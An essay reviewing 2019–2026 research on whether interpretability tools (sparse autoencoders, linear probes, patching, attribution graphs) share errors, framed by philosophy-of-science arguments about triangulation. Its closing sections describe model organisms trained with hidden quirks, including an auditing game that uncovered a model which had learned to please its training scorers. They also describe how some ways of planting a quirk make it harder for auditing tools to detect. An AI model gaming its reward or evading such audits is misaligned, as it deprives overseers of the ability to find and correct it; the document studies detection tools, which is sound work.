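Researchers usually find SAE features by how their activity varies with some behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is 0 in every text anyone has tried. One network outputs the first number, and another outputs the first number plus five times the second. On these texts the two networks behave identically, so no correlation, probe or other statistic computed from their activations and outputs can tell them apart. But adding 1 to the second number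 raises the second network's output by 5 and leaves the first's unchanged.

In the experiments, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the span of the observed activations. Each group contained at most 11 prompts, so a larger sample might have covered more of it. The argument also covers only statistics, and anyone who has the network can calculate ∇F(h), which supplies the missing information.

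So patching provides evidence that the other two lack, but it can also put a network into states that ordinary text never produces. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, discusses an example that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, in which a patch works through a disconnected part and a dormant part. In a simple version, the first number in an activation is 1 for Eiffel Tower sentences and −1 for Colosseum sentences, but it doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second number controls the answer but is 0 in all these sentences.

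Now suppose a researcher tests the direction halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2. A probe along this direction gives 0.71 for every Eiffel Tower sentence and −0.71 for every Colosseum sentence, which separates them perfectly. To patch it, the researcher moves the Colosseum activation (−1, 0) along the direction until its score is also 0.71, which means adding (1, 1) to get (0, 1). The dormant number is now 1, and the answer changes. The probe and the patch both suggest that the network uses this direction to tell the landmarks apart, but it does not. The survey therefore recommends checking whether the effect travels along the path that the network ordinarily uses.

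### The same activations

Activations depend on the text as well as on the network. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations" rather than the features the network uses in its computations.

In the discussion beneath the essay, a reader gave the example of activations that lie along a curve in a plane because the subject matter of the texts varies that way. If the next layer merely rotates the plane, it rotates points off the curve in the same way, so the curve makes no difference to what the layer does. An SAE will still divide the curve into features, and a probe can learn to recognise a stretch of it. The reader added that a transcoder would also divide the curve into features, since the curve is present both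 before and after the rotation, and the authors agreed.

Van Fraassen's common-input objection is stronger here than it was for the platelets, because a probe and an SAE may both be finding a pattern in the input text. If so, their agreement is not evidence about what the network uses.

Others in the discussion answered that a researcher can simply change the feature and see whether the output responds as expected. The authors replied that this gives some sign of whether a feature matters, but would not distinguish the network's real feature from a direction close to it. That is a high standard, since a near match is enough for many purposes. A biologist who injects a fluid near the right compartment has also learned something.

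### The linear assumption

Probes and SAEs both look for directions, so they can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose a network stored the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a unit circle. A probe for Wednesday would succeed, because projecting onto Wednesday's direction gives 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day. An SAE could reconstruct every point with one active feature per day. Both methods would then appear to show seven separate concepts, and someone comparing their results feature by feature would miss that the network had stored a cycle, in which Sunday is next to Monday. Plotting the seven directions together would reveal the cycle.

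The sparsity penalty adds a bias of its own. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, so that a red square is the sum of a "red" direction and a "square" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with features for red, blue, square and circle needs two active features of strength 1, so its penalty is 2λ. An SAE with features for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle needs one active feature of strength √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. Both dictionaries have four entries and rebuild the activation perfectly, but training favours the combined one, which the network does not use. With many colours and shapes, the combined dictionary would need far more entries, and the Apollo paper acknowledges that an SAE may then learn the separate features. Its point is that sparsity does not show which dictionary the network uses.

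Patching a whole activation avoids the linear assumption because it copies everything at that place, whether the network represents it linearly or not. Many circuits, however, now consist of learned features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way of combining two kinds of description, and warns that SAE features are not the only possible way to divide up a network's activity. Any flaw in that division carries over to circuits built from those features.

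Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, combine all the tools. They train a probe, then draw an attribution graph that explains the probe's score, w · h, instead of the next token's score. The graph helps explain why a probe responds to a particular sentence, but it cannot confirm that the probe has the right name. If a probe named for one concept actually tracks another, the graph will correctly show how the network computes the second concept.

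### A cue in the shared text

Probes often track the wrong property because two properties occur together in the text. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 short biographies, 500 of male professors and 500 of female nurses, to test whether a network represents people's jobs. In the activation, one number is 1 where the text says "he" and −1 where it says "she", and another is 0.2 for a professor and −0.2 for a nurse.

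When a probe's weights start at zero, training moves each one in proportion to the average product of the label (1 for professor, −1 for nurse) and the activation. Here that average is (1, 0.2), so the probe gives five times as much weight to the pronoun as to the job. With weights of 1 and 0.2, a professor scores 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04 and a nurse scores −1.04, so the probe classifies every example correctly.

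The SAE may have learned separate "he" and "professor" features from a much broader collection of texts, but the researcher still has to pick the one that corresponds to the concept. Karvonen and colleagues use a common method, which compares each feature's average activity in the two groups. The "he" feature averages 1 among the professors and 0 among the nurses, a difference of 1. The difference for the "professor" feature is only 0.2, so the researcher picks "he" and labels it "professor".

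The probe and the feature now agree on all 1,000 biographies, and will agree on another 1,000 from the same source. Patching does not expose the mistake either. Copying the activation from a professor's biography into a nurse's replaces both numbers, so the network's answer changes whichever one it uses. But a female professor's biography scores −1 + 0.04 = −0.96 on the probe and does not activate the chosen feature, so both tools misclassify her as a nurse.

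The remedy is to change the text. With 250 biographies of each of the four kinds, the average product becomes (0, 0.2) and the difference for the "he" feature falls to 0, so both tools then pick out the job. Like leaving out the fixative in the study of mesosomes, this varies the step that the tools share. Running more tools on the original biographies would leave that step unchanged.

Researchers know about the problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, lists coincidental patterns in the data among the ways these methods mislead. Palit and colleagues chose paired texts for their toxicity probe so that it could not just detect offensive keywords. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes for telling true statements from false ones did not work well on other kinds of sentence, so Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new sets of statements to address the objection.

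### Are SAEs calibrated on probes?

Van Fraassen's calibration objection would apply to these tools if researchers used one of them to judge another. SAEBench, the benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues built for comparing SAEs, gives some reason to think they do. It has eight scores, and linear probes play a part in four:

- **Sparse probing** picks the few features that best separate two labelled groups and trains a probe on them alone.
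- **Feature absorption** tests whether a feature for, say, words beginning with S has gaps that other features fill. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that it looks for features that lie along a linear probe's direction and are active in place of the expected ones.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts from a probe that has deliberately learned gender along with profession, and measures how far switching off a few SAE features cures it.
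- **Targeted probe perturbation** switches off the features for one class and checks that only that class's probe suffers.

The other four use no probes. They include how well the network predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces the activation, and whether another language model can describe what a feature responds to. The audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) mentions another probing score that was added to the benchmark after publication.

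The calibration objection therefore has some force. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs, and a researcher who keeps the one with the best scores is like a microscopist who tries 200 dyes and keeps the one whose spots match the electron micrograph. If this SAE then agrees with a probe about professions, that agreement was part of the reason it was chosen.

But the loss used to train a standard SAE doesn't involve a probe, and the labels behind the scores are mostly facts about the text, such as a word's first letter, which anyone can check without a probe or an SAE. The benchmark also covers few concepts, and agreement about a concept that wasn't used to choose the SAE is still some evidence.

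A large dictionary creates a separate risk that some feature will match the labels by chance. Suppose there are 65,000 features, each active on a random half of the test sentences. With 10 labelled sentences, the chance that a given feature matches the labels exactly is 1 in 1,024, so about 63 features will match by luck. With 40 sentences, the chance that even one feature matches is about 1 in 17 million. Testing the chosen feature on fresh sentences also removes most of the risk. Neither precaution helps with a cue like the pronoun, which also appears in the fresh sentences.

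### Evidence that starts somewhere else

Behavioural tests examine the network's outputs, without using activations or directions. For example, a researcher could ask the network about a woman who is a professor and read its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field undervalues such tests. It recommends carefully designed studies of edge cases and patterns of failure, since different methods of solving a problem tend to fail in different places.

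Behaviour is limited evidence because many different mechanisms can produce the same answers. It can also miss things the network represents. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then continues neutrally. The next word may be harmless even if the network represents the toxicity, and in their experiments removing the features behind a concept probe often did not change the next word. A behavioural test that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that the representation is absent, just as a microscope that does not respond to calcium can't show that calcium is absent.

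Weights are another source. They do not change with the input text, so a cue in the text cannot put a pattern there after training. Kendiukhov describes how early work on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, derived what each could do from its structure. A transformer with no layers can only predict each token from the one before. One attention layer, which moves information between tokens, lets it also use patterns of the form "A … B, then C". Two layers can together form an *induction head*, which looks up what followed a token the first time it appeared and predicts the same thing when the token appears again.

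However, weights are not labelled with what they represent either. A participant in the discussion of the Apollo essay remarked that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, but would still need to know what A and B are to tell whether it is safe. Identifying A and B requires text or behaviour, so an analysis of weights can check a probe-based account of how something is computed better than an account of what that thing is.

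Training history provides a different check. Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers in 2022, and Kendiukhov reports that all those with more than one layer changed suddenly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Earlier text in a passage had helped them little in predicting later text, but after the change it helped much more. Induction heads formed at the same time. An induction head's structure requires more than one layer, and the one-layer network did not go through the change.

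The three lines of evidence have little in common, since one comes from the mathematics of the network, one from its weights and attention during training, and one from its predictions. Something else that needs two layers might have appeared at the same moment, so the timing alone does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement. But a single misleading cue in a set of labelled sentences could not have produced all three lines of evidence.

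Researchers can also control what a network learns. In studies that Kendiukhov reviews, they continued training a model on facts new to it and watched a circuit for those facts form, first roughly and then more efficiently. They knew which text was responsible because they had supplied it. Running the same probe on many saved stages of training is a weaker check, because a probe that tracks pronouns will track them at every stage.

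### Philosophy in the interpretability literature

Interpretability researchers and the philosophers who work with them have asked for most of what triangulation requires without using the word. Williams and colleagues draw on philosophical work about mechanisms, which explains a phenomenon by the organised activity of parts, and mention neither Hacking nor triangulation in their main text. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences, and Hu and colleagues model their approach on neuroscience.

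Hu and colleagues come closest to Hacking's concern. They start from the principle that every finding depends on how researchers measured it. When a network trained on, say, biological data suggests something about biology, they also want researchers to test it independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the network itself. For claims about the network alone, they rely mainly on a sequence of sharper interventions, which improves one kind of evidence without adding another.

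*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a relative of Hacking's argument, Putnam's argument from the success of science. If an explanation of a network predicts its activations very well at every layer, and if interventions show that those activations are real representations, then we have reason to think the explanation roughly corresponds to what the network is doing. Hacking carefully distinguished his argument from Putnam's. An explanation could predict activations well because it captures structure in the text, so the paper's argument depends almost entirely on the condition about interventions. An argument from coincidence would require a second method with different likely errors.

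Readers need to know what each method assumes. *Position* (2026) examines ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods, and argues that researchers who make causal claims must disclose the assumptions behind them. If they did, readers could see which assumptions two papers share.

SAEs of different sizes divide the same activity into finer or coarser features. Many researchers treat this as a fault because they assume that one division is correct. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which description is the true one, and that a division is good if it helps people understand, predict and control the network. On this view, two tools can disagree about how many features there are without either having produced an artifact, which complicates any comparison between them. The reply applies to differences of scale, such as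 "red square" against "red" and "square", but not to the mislabelled pronoun feature, which gives wrong predictions about every woman who is a professor.

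## Experiments that compare interpretability tools (2019–2026)

To find out how often probes, SAEs and interventions go wrong together, researchers have to run them on the same network and compare the results. They have done this with ordinary language models, with networks where there should be little to find, and with networks in which someone planted an answer. An argument from coincidence depends on how closely the tools agree and how often they would have agreed anyway. Several of these experiments measure both, though hardly anyone designed them to test such an argument.

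### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe picks up with what drives a network's answers. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about topics such as cities and inventors, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They used a probe designed by other researchers, which separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They also applied an SAE with 16,384 features to the same layer.

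They ranked the SAE's features in two ways. Let d be a feature's direction, w the probe's weights, and M the network's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Then

probe ranking: |w · d|,

gradient ranking: the average of |∇M · d| over the statements.

Features rank high on the probe list if they point in the same direction as the probe, and high on the gradient list if changing their strength would quickly change the answer. The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common, about 20 times the 0.6 expected by chance (100 × 100 / 16,384), but the other 88 on each list were missing from the other's top 100.

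Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time from the activations and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
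| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing features that were high on both rankings changed about twice as many answers as removing the top features of either ranking alone. The intervention thus confirmed that the agreement between these two imperfect methods was informative. Removing the shared features took away only 5.7 per cent of the activation's length on average, compared with 13.9 per cent for the top features of the probe ranking, so the larger effect did not come from removing more of the activation.

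The fourth row makes the agreement less impressive. Tiwari and colleagues chose those features by how active each one was as well as how well it lined up with the probe. A feature with alignment 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with alignment 0.3 and strength 5 adds 1.5, yet the probe ranking puts the first higher. Correcting this changed more answers than combining the two rankings did, and nearly as many as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1 per cent. As Hudson would have expected, one improved method did better than two crude ones that agreed.

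Both rankings used the same SAE, layer and statements, and the removals used that SAE too. If the SAE had merged two concepts into one feature, every row of the table would contain the mistake. Only the test that removed the whole probe direction did not use the SAE.

The answer words may be another shared cue. In one batch of 800, 90 answers changed when the shared features were missing. Of those, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the network became less accurate. Some of the shared features may promote the word "True" without representing whether a statement is true. Repeating the experiment with arbitrary letters in place of the two words, and swapping which letter means which, would help to test this. The result also comes from one model and one layer.

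### Probes built from SAE features

If SAE features are the concepts a network uses, a probe trained on them should learn faster and make fewer silly mistakes than a probe trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or a sentence mentions a living room. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

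They asked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates helps a researcher who trains several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then tests it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were few, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong.

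In the most relevant test for shared error, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered versions of the text, such as translations. If plain probes relied on surface cues and SAE probes on concepts, the SAE probes should have done better on the altered text, but they often did worse than plain logistic regression. The eight SAE features that best separated the living-room sentences from the others included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score on altered text by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was 0.052 on a task about logical entailment.

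An SAE does not protect a researcher from accidental patterns in the labelled examples, since the researcher uses those examples to choose among its features. The comparison is less informative about whether the two kinds of probe fail on the same sentences, because average scores cannot show that. An argument from coincidence needs the errors listed sentence by sentence.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

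The previous section described Guo and colleagues' proof that correlations need not reveal the effect of an intervention. They also measured how often this matters in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model and 11 tasks, including capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that their statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large.

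For each removal with a measurable effect, Guo and colleagues checked whether a probe and a gradient had predicted the effect's direction, up or down. The gradient was right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. On three of the models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the selected features that did have an effect. Almost all of these features were never active on the last word of the prompt, the only place where the probe was applied.

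The probes also greatly exaggerated the features' effects. When Guo and colleagues chose features by the size of their probe weights, those weights were typically more than 100 times the effect of a small push along the feature's direction. One reason is that a number's probe weight can reflect the effects of anything that varies with it. For example, if two numbers in an activation are always equal and the network uses only the second, a probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, even though changing the first does nothing.

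Some statistics that look like separate evidence for a feature are nearly the same measurement. Let s be a feature's strength and Y a label that is 1 for a fraction p of the texts and 0 for the rest. Then

weight of a one-feature linear probe = cov(s, Y) / var(s),

difference between the two group averages = cov(s, Y) / (p(1 − p)),

correlation = cov(s, Y) / (sd(s) × sd(Y)).

All three scores have the same numerator, the covariance, which measures how far the strength and the label rise and fall together. The denominators only change the units, so the scores always have the same sign. They may rank features somewhat differently, because some features vary more than others, but finding that a feature stands out on all three gives little more evidence than one score would.

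The gradient's agreement with small interventions isn't the kind of coincidence Hacking's argument relies on either, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change, so the two have to agree if the software is correct. Larger interventions do test the gradient, and when Guo and colleagues increased features to five times their greatest observed strength, its predictions were badly wrong for most of them.

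### Random labels and random networks

Probes were the first of these tools to be tested with a control in which there should be nothing to find. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. If a probe scored 95 per cent on real grammatical labels and 90 per cent on random ones, most of its success could come from its own learning.

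SAE researchers can randomise the network instead of the labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of openly published language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained network with copies that had random weights and therefore could not predict text.

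To score the features, a language model wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to. It was then given passages with some words highlighted and used the explanation to identify which highlighting was correct. In the larger networks, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained network. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh noise in place of each word, the scores dropped almost to the level of guessing.

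A random network therefore still contains structure for a tool to find. Each time the word "dog" appears, it starts out as the same list of numbers, and the network's random weights turn it into another list that still depends heavily on that word. An SAE can find a "dog" feature there, and an explanation that says "dog" will be accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned the concept in training.

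Heap and colleagues found one measure that does distinguish trained networks from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones. The scores also separated the two kinds of network better in small models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* (2024) compared the features themselves by matching SAEs from a randomised and an ordinary Pythia model with 70 million weights. It found only a small similarity, which suggests that most features differ even when their scores look alike.

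### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and limited what the SAE could learn. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. In another they fixed the encoder and trained the directions. In a third, the directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points. They trained all three versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and ran four standard tests on each.

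| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in the network | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Anyone who argues that an SAE is good because four different tests agree must explain why the tests agree almost as well about the crippled SAEs. If a test is equally likely to give a good result whether or not an SAE has found real features, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the combined ratio of four such tests is also 1. Even the editing test, which intervenes on the network, did not distinguish the trained SAE from the crippled ones.

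The directions in the third version were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so up to 36 per cent of its squared length could come from a learned component at right angles to that start. The SAE may have learned something real in that component. The results therefore show that these four tests are poor at telling whether SAE features are meaningful, not that the features are meaningless.

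### Reasoning or task format?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, looked for a cue like the pronoun in the professors and nurses example. Researchers have claimed that language models use distinct representations for different kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which covered deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the likeliest explanation), and ran them through Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy on questions it had not been trained on.

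This result passes a random-label control. An activation in this model has 5,120 numbers and there were only 750 questions, so a linear probe could fit any labels on its training questions. But when Sahoo and colleagues shuffled the labels 5,000 times, the probes trained on shuffled labels did worse on the held-out questions, which rules out memorisation as the explanation. The probe could still be detecting the benchmark instead of the kind of reasoning, because each kind came from a different benchmark with its own vocabulary and layout. A probe for the benchmark also scored 100 per cent, but it was the same probe, since both sets of labels divide the questions identically.

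Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They concluded that format explains the whole effect.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test would almost certainly have come out the same way even if the network represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Predicting activations from the benchmark amounts to finding each benchmark's average activation, and subtracting it leaves all three groups with the same average. A linear classifier of this type learns from differences between group averages, so without any, its best weights are practically zero and it can only guess.

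Sahoo and colleagues also reported that "three independent analyses" support their conclusion. The first is the test just described. The second compared the network's written reasoning with descriptions of the three styles and found the expected style 42.5 per cent of the time. They treat this as close to the 33.3 per cent expected by chance, but over several hundred answers a nine-point gap is unlikely to be luck. The third pushed activations from one kind of reasoning towards another. Five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the intended one, but with so few random directions, the intended one had to beat all of them to reach the usual 5 per cent level of significance.

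When several methods find nothing, they may all be too insensitive to detect what is there. The frozen sections of bacteria were good evidence against mesosomes because they clearly showed the adjacent membrane, and these tests had no such comparison. Sahoo and colleagues did establish that a probe's accuracy is not evidence about reasoning if each kind of reasoning comes from its own benchmark. Earlier studies with that design share the flaw, so their agreement adds little. Someone could settle the matter by writing all three kinds of question in each format, just as one would collect biographies of male nurses and female professors to separate gender from profession.

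### New seeds and small changes of threshold

An SAE's weights start out random, and a number called the seed determines them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data from the same network and changed only the seed. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared under both seeds. They saw this instability in three models, and it was worse in SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features than in the older type with a sparsity penalty. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

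An SAE feature that reappears under a new seed may still not be real, because every run uses the same text, activations and linear assumption. Similarly, ten batches of bacteria fixed with the same chemical can all show the same artefact. If a feature disappears under a new seed, chance played a part in producing it.

Part of the instability comes from the rule for keeping features. Suppose an SAE keeps only its two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If a change elsewhere lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature takes its place. The second feature's output drops from 3.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9, though no score moved by more than 0.2.

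Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of published SAEs for small Pythia models, each pair covering two successive layers. Switching off one feature in the first layer changed which features were selected in the second in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, and the features that entered or left made up most of the measured change. Attribution graphs usually ignore this, because they predict only how the features already selected will change. Letting the graph reselect the features cut its typical error from 0.74 to 0.12 on one pair, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

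The corrected graph, though more accurate, was worse at predicting what the network does. Li put the predicted features back into the network and measured its preference for the right verb form, as in "the dogs run". The corrected graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's output jumps by more than the activation does, and the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild offsets the excess. Much of the jump is therefore an artifact of the SAE, even if two graphs both show it.

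Thresholds can create false disagreement too. Li trained SAEs from several seeds and rewrote the graph from one SAE using the features of another. This reproduced 85 per cent of the graph (by squared size) with all of the second SAE's features, but only 47 per cent with those above its threshold. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features nearest the threshold recovered about three quarters of the loss. The two SAEs contained much the same information and looked different mainly because of their thresholds. Laboratories that count dense granules in platelets have a similar difficulty with dots that barely meet or miss the criteria for a granule.

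### Planted answers

None of these controls can show that a tool finds the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary network. Hacking could trust the image of a grid because people had made the grid, and interpretability researchers have made networks for the same reason. The cleanest method is to write a short program and compile it into a network's weights with a tool such as Tracr, so that every step of the computation is known. These networks are easier to interpret than ordinary ones, because their variables are laid out more neatly than training usually leaves them. Benchmarks such as MIB (2025) also test tools on ordinary models, where the right circuit is unknown, so they mostly have to score a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the network's behaviour.

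Korznikov and colleagues planted features in artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover the directions. Each SAE had the correct number of features and the correct average number active at a time.

When every direction was equally common, one kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 67 per cent of their variance, but recovered almost none of the directions; one recovered 3 out of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real networks, all four SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but the best recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent. The directions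 they recovered were mostly the most common ones.

An SAE can rebuild an activation well with the wrong features because there are many ways to build the same activation. Even 20 random directions would account for about a fifth of a typical list of 100 numbers, and an SAE can pick the best 20 out of 3,200. Three of the SAE types rebuilt the data about equally well, but all three failed at the task that mattered.

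This test was more crowded than a real network. It had 20 active features for every 100 numbers, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 80 to 320 for 2,304 numbers. A real network may therefore be easier in that respect, but it may be harder in others because its features need not be random directions that add up neatly. Failure on planted features is a reason to doubt that good reconstruction means correct features, though success would not prove that an SAE finds the features of a language model.

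### How the quirk got in

To test tools on something closer to a real model, researchers train an existing language model to have a secret habit and ask others to find it. They call such models *model organisms*, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. In an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, teams who did not know the secret worked out that a model had learned to please the systems that score its answers in training. Their tools included SAEs. Because the builders knew the answer, this is one of the clearest confirmations that the tools can work.

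In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much such successes depend on how a quirk was put into the model. They built 61 small models, each with about a billion weights and one of three harmless quirks. Some treated false claims about baking cakes as true, some favored Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military.

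The researchers used seven training methods. Most trained a finished model on examples of the quirk, which were conversations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers. One method instead rewrote part of the model's original training data, which is closer to how a habit might arise by accident. The researchers also trained 96 more models on the first models' answers. For each quirk, they tried to make the models display it equally often, so that a tool could not succeed merely because one model showed it more strongly.

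They tried four tools on these models:

- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Steering** adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model writes, and the experimenter looks for the quirk in the text.
- **The logit lens** turns an activation into the words it would predict if it were the last layer's output.
- **The Jacobian lens** does the same with a correction for what the later layers do.

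How easily the tools exposed a quirk varied widely between models that displayed it equally often. An investigator using activation oracles identified the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models that had learned it directly, but 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. When that other model had itself learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the rate was 5.6 per cent. Models that had the quirk in their original training were also among the hardest to investigate. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between training methods are not just noise.

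The order of difficulty also varied by quirk, base model and tool. When tools give different results about which models are transparent, success with one tool on one model is little evidence about the others. The four tools were also not all independent, because steering and the two lenses started from the same differences between the activations of the altered model and the original. The two lenses do the same calculation at the last layer, which explains some of the similarity between their results.

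Subtracting the original model's activations from the altered model's may have helped the tools most, because it leaves whatever the extra training changed. Intensive training on one topic can leave marks, such as an odd style, that a tool may detect more easily than the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this may be why models that learned from a teacher's ordinary answers were harder for the tools, since those answers lack the odd style. Such a mark would be an artifact of preparation, like a fold that a fixative makes in a membrane. The tools also did worse without an earlier version that differed from the model only by the habit an auditor was looking for, and an ordinary company model has no such version.

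Success on these models therefore carries over to ordinary networks only in part. Kitcher's Galilean strategy is to trust an instrument just beyond the cases people can check, and Magnus added that this requires a positive reason to think the new cases are like the old ones. Here, performance usually fell as the method of planting became more realistic, which is evidence against that similarity. The tools may still be useful on large models, since the experiment used small models and harmless quirks. Szablewski and colleagues also left SAEs out of the main comparison because SAEs gave so little usable signal.

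A planted quirk also tests less than a grid does. The maker of a grid knows what shape is on the disc, but someone who trains a model to prefer Italian food knows only the behaviour, not how the weights produce it. A tool can therefore help an investigator identify the preference and still give a false account of the mechanism. Compiled networks and artificial activations can test an account of the mechanism, but they resemble real networks less. No one can yet plant a known mechanism in a realistic network.
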